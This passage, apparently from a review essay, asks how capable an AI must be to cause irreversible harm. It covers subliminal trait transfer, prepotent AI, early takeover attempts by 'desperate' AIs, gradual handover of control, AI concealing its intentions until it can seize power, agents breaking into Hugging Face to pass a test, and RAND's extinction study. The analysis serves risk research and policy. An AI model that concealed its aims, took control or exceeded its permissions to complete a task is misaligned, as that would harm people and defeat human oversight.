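Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how it works. When a model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers, $h$. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts this activity on average:

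$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over many prompts. The shift $v$ makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model produces. A student that learns to produce those numbers tends to acquire a similar shift, and so also favours cats. When Blank and colleagues removed $v$ from the teacher's activity, students acquired almost none of this preference. The trait doesn't usually pass between unrelated models, because a shift that makes one model favour cats affects numbers differently in another.

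Subliminal learning may be much less robust than it first appeared. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its standard opening instruction was present. Without that instruction, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

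Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training. This makes it hard to accept van der Weijden and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is a real concern for realistic training, since their experiments used LoRA on small models. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in much larger OpenAI models, using a training service whose method isn't public. They found it for misaligned behaviour as well as for favourite animals. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in models that process images and is stronger with more training data.

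A developer who uses one model's output to train its successor should test the successor's behaviour under many different instructions, because reading the training data is not enough.

### How alien are language models?

Sotala wrote in 2012 that an artificial general intelligence might have "little or no resemblance to the human psyche". He was thinking of machines built on principles from computer science. Language models instead learn by predicting human writing, which they do better if they use concepts such as money and illness much as people do.

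Different models may also come to organise their knowledge in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that this happens even in networks that learn from different material, such as images and text. They measured how closely two networks agreed on which items are most similar. Better language models matched a vision model more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. Kim and colleagues point to later work that translated one model's internal representations into another's, and suggest that such similarities may explain why models share errors.

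Two models could have similar relations between concepts and still encode each concept differently, just as two maps can show the same streets but use different grid references. A reference copied from one map leads to the wrong place on the other, but anyone who works out the conversion can translate between them. Similar relations between concepts therefore need not conflict with Blank and colleagues' explanation that subliminal learning fails between unrelated models because they represent concepts differently.

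Similarity between AI models doesn't prove that they resemble human minds, and human-like output can hide a very different process. A model can write "I double-checked the dose", as a careful pharmacist would, without having checked anything. Training on human text may therefore make a model both less alien and easier to misread than a system like Deep Blue, which only played chess.

### Do unfamiliar minds have unfamiliar aims?

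The fourth premise of the argument from hardware to catastrophe is that the AI's aims conflict with ours. Sotala supports it by noting that human preferences are complex and poorly understood. Perhaps only a narrow subset of possible goals would lead to results that people like.

This may be true of conceivable goals, but developers don't choose among them at random. To conclude that a particular AI probably has harmful aims, we need to know how its training selects them, and we can learn little about that from its architecture. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made some of its answers hostile to humans without changing its architecture. Humans also share one brain design, yet some devote themselves to caring for others and some commit murder.

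An unfamiliar architecture takes away some reasons for confidence. A newly hired pharmacist needs a salary, fears prison and probably feels some sympathy for patients. Employers rely on such motives without testing for them, but they can't assume an AI has them, because its motives depend on what training happened to produce.

That leads to conflict only if the AI pursues some result over many steps and keeps going when people object. The result, or the easiest way to reach it, must also take away something people want to keep. Sotala argued in 2010 that an AI needn't be hostile for this to happen, because it might need our resources. Almost any large task is easier with more money and computers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. But companies want resources too, and they mostly buy them rather than steal them because theft is risky. An AI no smarter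 than a person would face similar risks. It would have more reason to steal if it couldn't legally own anything or expected nobody to notice.

A simple error can cause some of the same harm as a conflicting aim. If all thousand instances read micrograms as milligrams on a new label, patients will receive a thousand times the right dose, even though the AI isn't trying to hurt them. But because the harm is unintended, the AI won't try to hide it or look for another way to cause it when someone intervenes. The damage depends on how much the AI controls and how long people take to notice. They may take longer if they think of the AI as a careful colleague and look for the cause elsewhere.

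Misuse can more fully take the place of a conflicting aim in the AI, because a human attacker is already hostile and adapts when a defence works. Nief and colleagues worry that an attacker could use subliminal learning to plant a trait in a model through harmless-looking data, though by their own results the method would be unreliable. An attacker with access to a capable model can more easily tell it what to do.

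## How capable must an AI be to do irreversible damage?

An existential catastrophe leaves nobody in a position to recover. By contrast, a hospital chain that discovers a dosing error by its AI can switch the AI off, treat the surviving patients and change its procedures. Even after a pandemic that killed a large part of the world's population, the survivors could rebuild.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that an AI could threaten human survival without being superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a human. They agree that superintelligence would plausibly be enough. But Bostrom's 1998 definition of it covers almost every mental ability, including wisdom and social skills, and they think an AI could be dangerous with only some of these. They therefore propose a term that describes an AI's effect on the world instead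 of how well it thinks.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology "prepotent" if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat in a way that meets two conditions:

- **At least as impactful as humanity.** The changes would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- **Unstoppable to humanity.** No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the changes, even if they all agreed to try. Being able to alter the form of the changes doesn't count as stopping them.

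The definition of prepotent AI doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. The AI also doesn't have to be a single machine, since Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. In one of their examples, a company releases a powerful system that isn't prepotent because it lacks a key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system becomes prepotent by finding and using it, although neither group built a prepotent AI.

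The second condition is very demanding because it sets aside disagreement, the usual reason people fail to stop things. Critch and Krueger mention cases where people fail to survive a prepotent system's effects, even though they have the chance to "right to the very end". A system that people could have switched off altogether would not count as prepotent, but it could still kill them if they failed to switch it off. So how capable an AI must be to do irreversible damage depends partly on how badly people respond.

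### Three ways to become unstoppable

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each make an AI prepotent. They are far from equally good examples of a lesser system.

*Technological autonomy* means outperforming the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined at independent research and engineering. Such an AI might lack tact or moral wisdom, so it could fall outside Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But most people who think that only superintelligence is dangerous would call this AI superintelligent, so the example does little to refute them.

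*Replication speed* means making copies and consuming the Earth's resources too fast for civilisation to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare this with a virus that kills a large animal. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense and only has to get past the immune system. Simple things can destroy complex ones this way, but a virus relies on the animal's cells for the machinery to copy itself. An AI's copies need chips, which come from factories that people operate. A machine that could build more of its kind from raw materials would remove this limit, but unless people invent it, an AI may need technological autonomy to do so.

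*Social acumen* means manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent and attribute it in large part to Hitler's influential words. Hitler was not superintelligent, so human abilities can clearly be enough for mass murder. But he needed millions of people to carry out his orders, and a coalition of other countries defeated him twelve years after he took power. An AI might persuade better than any human, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments most of the persuasive effect had worn off months later.

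These examples show that an AI could conceivably be prepotent without being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger claim little more than that, and say their main goal is not to show that an existential catastrophe is likely. They wrote in 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk.

### The human fragility argument

A prepotent AI could in principle transform the world in ways people like, but Critch and Krueger's Human Fragility Argument is a reason to expect the opposite.

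People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. We need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, air without too many poisons, and suitable pressure, temperature and radiation. Machines already work under the sea and on Mars, so an AI could keep running after changes that would kill us. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the whole Earth in ways people can't stop. Each particular way of dying out may be unlikely, but there are many, so if the changes continue for long enough, they will probably push at least one of these conditions out of the range we can tolerate.

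Suppose that human survival depends on $k$ conditions and that the AI's activities have a probability $q$ of ruining each one, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them remain satisfactory is

$$P(\text{survival}) = (1-q)^k$$

If humanity's survival depends on 20 conditions and each has a 10% chance of being ruined, humanity has about a 12% chance of surviving. If each condition has only a 1% chance of being ruined, the chance of survival is about 82%.

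The argument is therefore strong if nobody takes care, but much weaker otherwise. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI with an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But developers don't pick AI systems at random. The conditions also aren't independent, since an AI built to keep people alive would try to protect every condition they need. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort the world puts into safety, and they leave open how much would be enough. They also ask why anyone would take the risk when people could build very useful AI that isn't prepotent.

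An unstoppable AI is more frightening because humans are fragile, but that fragility doesn't make an AI harder to stop, so it isn't evidence about how intelligent an AI must be to become unstoppable.

### Doing lasting damage without winning

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argues that a superintelligence is worrying because we assume it has the mental abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with those abilities would be just as worrying even if it were hopeless at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

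How capable an AI must be to do irreversible damage depends on the world around it. The same skill at designing pathogens might threaten a country with poor disease surveillance but pose little danger to one with excellent vaccines. In some positions, an AI would need no special skill. Sotala points out that anyone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only human intelligence.

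Sotala also distinguishes two levels of strategic advantage. A *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, is enough superiority to dominate the world. A *major strategic advantage* is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which Sotala defines as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed the data centres it ran on would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one, because it would not have dominated the world.

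Sotala argues that competition could make a hostile AI attack early, rather than pretend to cooperate until it is sure to win, as is usually assumed. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now, which would rise to 60% after two more years of preparation. If there is a 95% chance that a rival AI will act first and shut it out, waiting gives it only a 3% chance. It does better to attack now, although it will almost certainly fail. In one version of this scenario, which Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many half-capable systems rebel because they expect to lose to a better one, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

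An AI that is probably too weak to win could therefore still have a reason to try. But this holds only if the AI would rather gamble on taking over than continue working for people. An AI that got even a modest part of what it wanted by cooperating would have something to lose, so a 5% chance of success might not tempt it.

A failed attack could still contribute to irreversible harm. Sotala worries about "global turbulence", a period in which institutions are under strain and governments find it harder to cooperate or plan ahead. Another AI project might then go wrong in a world less able to respond. But if the later AI has to be superintelligent to do irreversible damage, the first attack only made that damage easier. A less capable system would be the whole cause only if the damage it did became permanent without a superintelligent AI's help.

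### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could do irreversible damage. In the "decisive" scenario, a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster that ends humanity or cripples it for good. In the "accumulative" scenario, smaller AI-related disruptions weaken society's institutions over the years until a modest shock, which people could once have handled, causes an irreversible collapse.

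Her explanation uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections and may grow as it goes. Beyond some threshold, the system changes abruptly into a different state. This happens in power cuts when the failure of one station overloads others.

In her illustration, set in 2040, people can no longer agree on basic facts because convincing fake documents and videos are everywhere. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Citizens have stopped speaking freely because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. A government that few people trust,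 for example, will have trouble organising a response to an epidemic.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's risk factors make a separate catastrophe more likely, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account the accumulated damage is itself a large part of the catastrophe.

A simple calculation shows why the capability of any one system matters little here. Suppose a country has 100 units of spare capacity for emergencies, each disruption uses up 5, and repairs restore up to 12 a year.

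| Disruptions per year | Net loss per year | Time until the reserve is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Never |
| 3 | 3 units | About 33 years |
| 4 | 8 units | 12.5 years |

The numbers are made up, but they show that a small increase in the frequency of disruptions can turn a harmless situation into a ruinous one, even if each disruption is no worse than before. An AI that many people use badly could make disruptions more frequent more easily than a highly capable one that nobody uses.

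The argument is weakest on irreversibility. Countries have recovered from world wars, famines and plagues, and people usually put more effort into repairs when things keep breaking. In the example, a government that raised its repair rate to 20 units a year could withstand four disruptions indefinitely. Kasirzadeh's feedback loops would instead slow repairs by weakening institutions. Which effect would be stronger is an empirical question that a scenario set in 2040 can't answer. Her hypothesis is a good reason not to dismiss ordinary harms as irrelevant to existential risk, but it isn't evidence that they will add up to extinction.

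#### Handing over control

Gradual change could also put AI in charge without any collapse. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) includes this among four ways AIs might gain a decisive advantage. As AI systems make up more of the economy, people have more reason to develop them further and hand over control to them. Gradual change could also combine with the more sudden routes, because an AI that already had a great deal of power might find a way to get much more.

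In Sotala's 2018 version, companies and governments hand one function after another to narrow systems, and later upgrades make some of these systems generally intelligent. Everyone knows this is risky, but the systems are profitable and too much depends on them. He also imagines an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has always been right, so no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it, and in practice the AI makes the decisions.

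An AI can acquire power in this way without outsmarting humanity, as long as it does each job better or more cheaply than the person who did it before. But it may not keep that power, because people who regret the arrangement can try to reverse it. This could be ruinously expensive if nobody remembers how to run the power grid without AI, but the expense alone wouldn't make it impossible. The change would probably be permanent only if the AIs resisted, or if people lost the will or the skill to take back control.

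### Why MIRI draws the line at superintelligence

A modern army would easily defeat one from the eleventh century, and MIRI expects superintelligence to have the same sort of technological advantage over us. As a "minimum floor", MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant human scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal and never stop working. Each week, they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking.

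MIRI admits that experiments would slow down fast-thinking AIs. But people can get by with fewer experiments when each is expensive, as designers of space probes do by planning carefully and running simulations. Fast-thinking AIs could also concentrate on tiny machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to test than anything on a human scale. A superintelligence could prepare several attacks in secret and would need only one to succeed.

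The case for drawing the line there also depends on what people can do about weaker systems. MIRI doesn't give a separate proof that every weaker system can be stopped, but its reasoning suggests why many could be:

- **People can learn from mistakes they survive.** A developer who catches an AI misbehaving can investigate and try again. MIRI thinks this way of making progress fails when a single mistake could cause extinction.
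- **People can judge the work of weaker systems.** One of the main training methods rewards answers that human raters like. It already encourages flattery, but MIRI expects it to break down completely once an AI's plans are too complicated for people to understand.
- **People can turn off weaker systems.** MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI, meaning the legal powers, plans and knowledge of where the hardware is that they would need for a shutdown. It suggests that this would also help with "limited AI mishaps", such as bots spreading false information during a health emergency.

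Defenders of the superintelligence threshold can use these points to make a strong argument. Whatever route to extinction a lesser AI took, it would face many people who could adapt and learn from its first attack. Each attempt might have some chance of success, but people could improve their defences before the next one. A superintelligence could out-think people at every stage and anticipate those defences, so on this view it wouldn't depend on luck the way a lesser AI would.

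The argument has a gap. MIRI's own essay says that even "relatively unintelligent humans" can usually manage to behave well until they get a chance to seize power. An AI might therefore learn to hide its intentions long before it could defeat humanity, and its developers would then not see the mistakes they were supposed to learn from. The off switch is also only a proposal, and MIRI expects any response without one to be slow and confused. OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face incident is a mild example of what this might look like.

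MIRI's minimum for superintelligence is a group of human scientists who qualify because of their speed and numbers. If such a group could destroy us, an AI wouldn't need a better kind of mind than ours to do it. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a large population of human-level AIs could defeat humanity, though the AIs he described weren't thousands of times faster than people. Today's models aren't that fast either, so a company that just ran more copies of them would still fall far short of MIRI's minimum.

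#### How long would the human-level stage last?

The distinction between a human-level AI and a superintelligence matters little in practice if the first turns into the second within weeks. MIRI thinks the gap would be short. Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year. The size of the birth canal limited how large human brains could evolve to be, whereas an AI's owners can give it ten times the computing power by connecting more chips. An AI that could redesign itself might improve even faster.

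Go is a favourable example, since diplomacy and biology don't offer the same quick, automatically scored practice. But the general point is reasonable, because nothing about the human level makes it a natural stopping point for progress.

One commenter on MIRI's essay guessed that even three years with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. During that time, people could use such systems for safety research or defence. Another commenter doubted that anyone could model this period with much confidence. If MIRI is right that the period will be short, precautions have to be in place before human-level AI arrives, even if only superintelligence is lethal.

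### What would it take to kill everyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could physically cause human extinction in its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill us, and they counted a scenario as extinction only if nobody was left.

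They examined three methods. The table combines Vermeer's account with passages that The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes from the study.

| Method | Physical limits | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and would raise less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
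| Engineered pathogens | A combination might kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would have to be found and killed too | Could not be ruled out |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | A few hundred megatons could make the whole planet uninhabitable | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

Human extinction is hard to cause mostly because there are so many of us. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000 survivors from a population of eight billion, a disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of people. The gases are more alarming because survivors can't hide from the climate. People already produce more plastic each year, by mass, than the amount of gas required, but somebody would have to make the gas without international monitors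 noticing.

Attackers could also combine methods. According to RAND, a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors gathered. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
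2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical factories;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people.

Superintelligence is not one of the four conditions. A person could give an AI the objective, and a company that connected the AI to its factories could give it control. Persuasion and concealment are mental skills, but human criminals and spies have them. The fourth condition depends largely on how much of the economy runs without workers. A superintelligence might create all four conditions from a poor starting position, but a less intelligent AI would need most of them to be in place already. How intelligent such an AI must be therefore depends on what people have built and who they have allowed to control it.

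#### Does RAND's study ask the right question?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study considers only three known methods, although something much smarter than the researchers might think of others. This is a fair criticism of the study as a guide to superintelligence. But a human-level AI would probably think of much the same methods as human experts, so RAND's findings are more informative about the systems that matter here, and they suggest that such an AI would find it extremely difficult to cause human extinction.

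The reply's other main objection is that conquerors don't have to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Observatory argues that an AI could take control with similarly limited violence, and could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction.

A reader objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That limit is reasonable, but it means the result doesn't cover the other kind of existential catastrophe, in which people survive without control of their future. The Observatory is right that this takes less killing, but its example of the Dutch surrender supports its case less than it seems to. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and foreign armies ended the occupation five years later. An AI would need a comparable force to make people obey,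 and it would have to prevent anyone from ever undoing its victory.

### Can an AI survive without us?

RAND's fourth condition is the basis of one of the best arguments against extinction by AI in the near future. Computers need electricity and spare parts, which depend on mines, factories and power stations staffed by people. According to The Sociable, RAND's researchers expect that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI now depends would "almost certainly shut down". An AI that wiped us out before it could replace those workers would destroy its own means of survival.

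More intelligence doesn't automatically remove this dependence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", stress that intelligence is different from power. An AI that knows exactly how to build a robot factory still needs land, materials and machines, which people must either sell to it or fail to stop it from taking.

How much protection this gives depends on the AI's aims. An AI that wants to go on existing and understands what it relies on has a strong reason for restraint, but one that didn't care about its survival, or that was carrying out the plans of a suicidal cult, would not be deterred. The Observatory also suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people for any physical work, so it might not need robots at the start.

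Dependence on people is even less of an obstacle to an AI that seeks control and does not aim to kill anyone. Governments depend on farmers and electricians and still rule over them. An AI could keep people alive and working because it needed them. They would have some bargaining power, since a general strike would hurt the AI, but only if they could organise one without the AI detecting it. Each newly automated mine or factory would reduce the labour they could threaten to withhold, even if the AI became no more intelligent.

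### What would a ban on superintelligence catch?

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The statement does not call for restrictions on less capable AI.

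A ban limited to machines far beyond human ability would cover the system MIRI fears most. If the human-level stage is short, the ban might prevent the greatest danger while letting people keep the AI they already find useful. It would also be easier to support than a ban on AI in general.

A ban on superintelligence would be difficult to enforce because a regulator would have to recognise the system before anyone finished building it. MIRI warns that the point of no return is hard to predict. Critch and Krueger list unrecognised prepotence among the ways a catastrophe could begin. In their example, two groups each supply part of a dangerous system, which shows how a developer might help build one without knowing it. An effective ban would therefore have to stop work well short of its official threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,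 a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and other members of MIRI's governance team, takes this approach. It would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but preserve access to current, safe applications.

Other routes would be partly or wholly outside the ban:

| Route to irreversible harm | Would a ban on superintelligence prevent it? |
|---|---|
| One mind far better than any human's | Yes, if regulators recognised it in time |
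| Many fast copies of a human-level AI | Only if the definition included groups and speed |
| An early attack by an AI with a few crucial capabilities | No |
| Gradual handover of control to competent AIs | No, unless they later became superintelligent |
| Accumulated damage from widespread use | No |
| A person using AI to make a pathogen | No |

A rule based on how intelligent an AI is can't easily cover the last three, because the danger comes from how people use systems that may be no smarter than they are. Limits on a model's dangerous skills, like the thresholds companies already set for cyber and biological abilities, would address some misuse. Neither kind of rule prevents a government from giving a mediocre AI control of its power stations and dismissing everyone who knew how to run them.

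Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also forbid more of what people want AI for. According to the publisher's summary of Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, capabilities with catastrophic potential could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. If so, no single point on that scale separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Regulators could instead set separate conditions for what turns ability into power, such as permission to operate physical equipment without supervision, or enough hardware to run millions of copies. A human-level AI that answers questions and one that runs a chemical plant would then face different rules, even if they were the same model.
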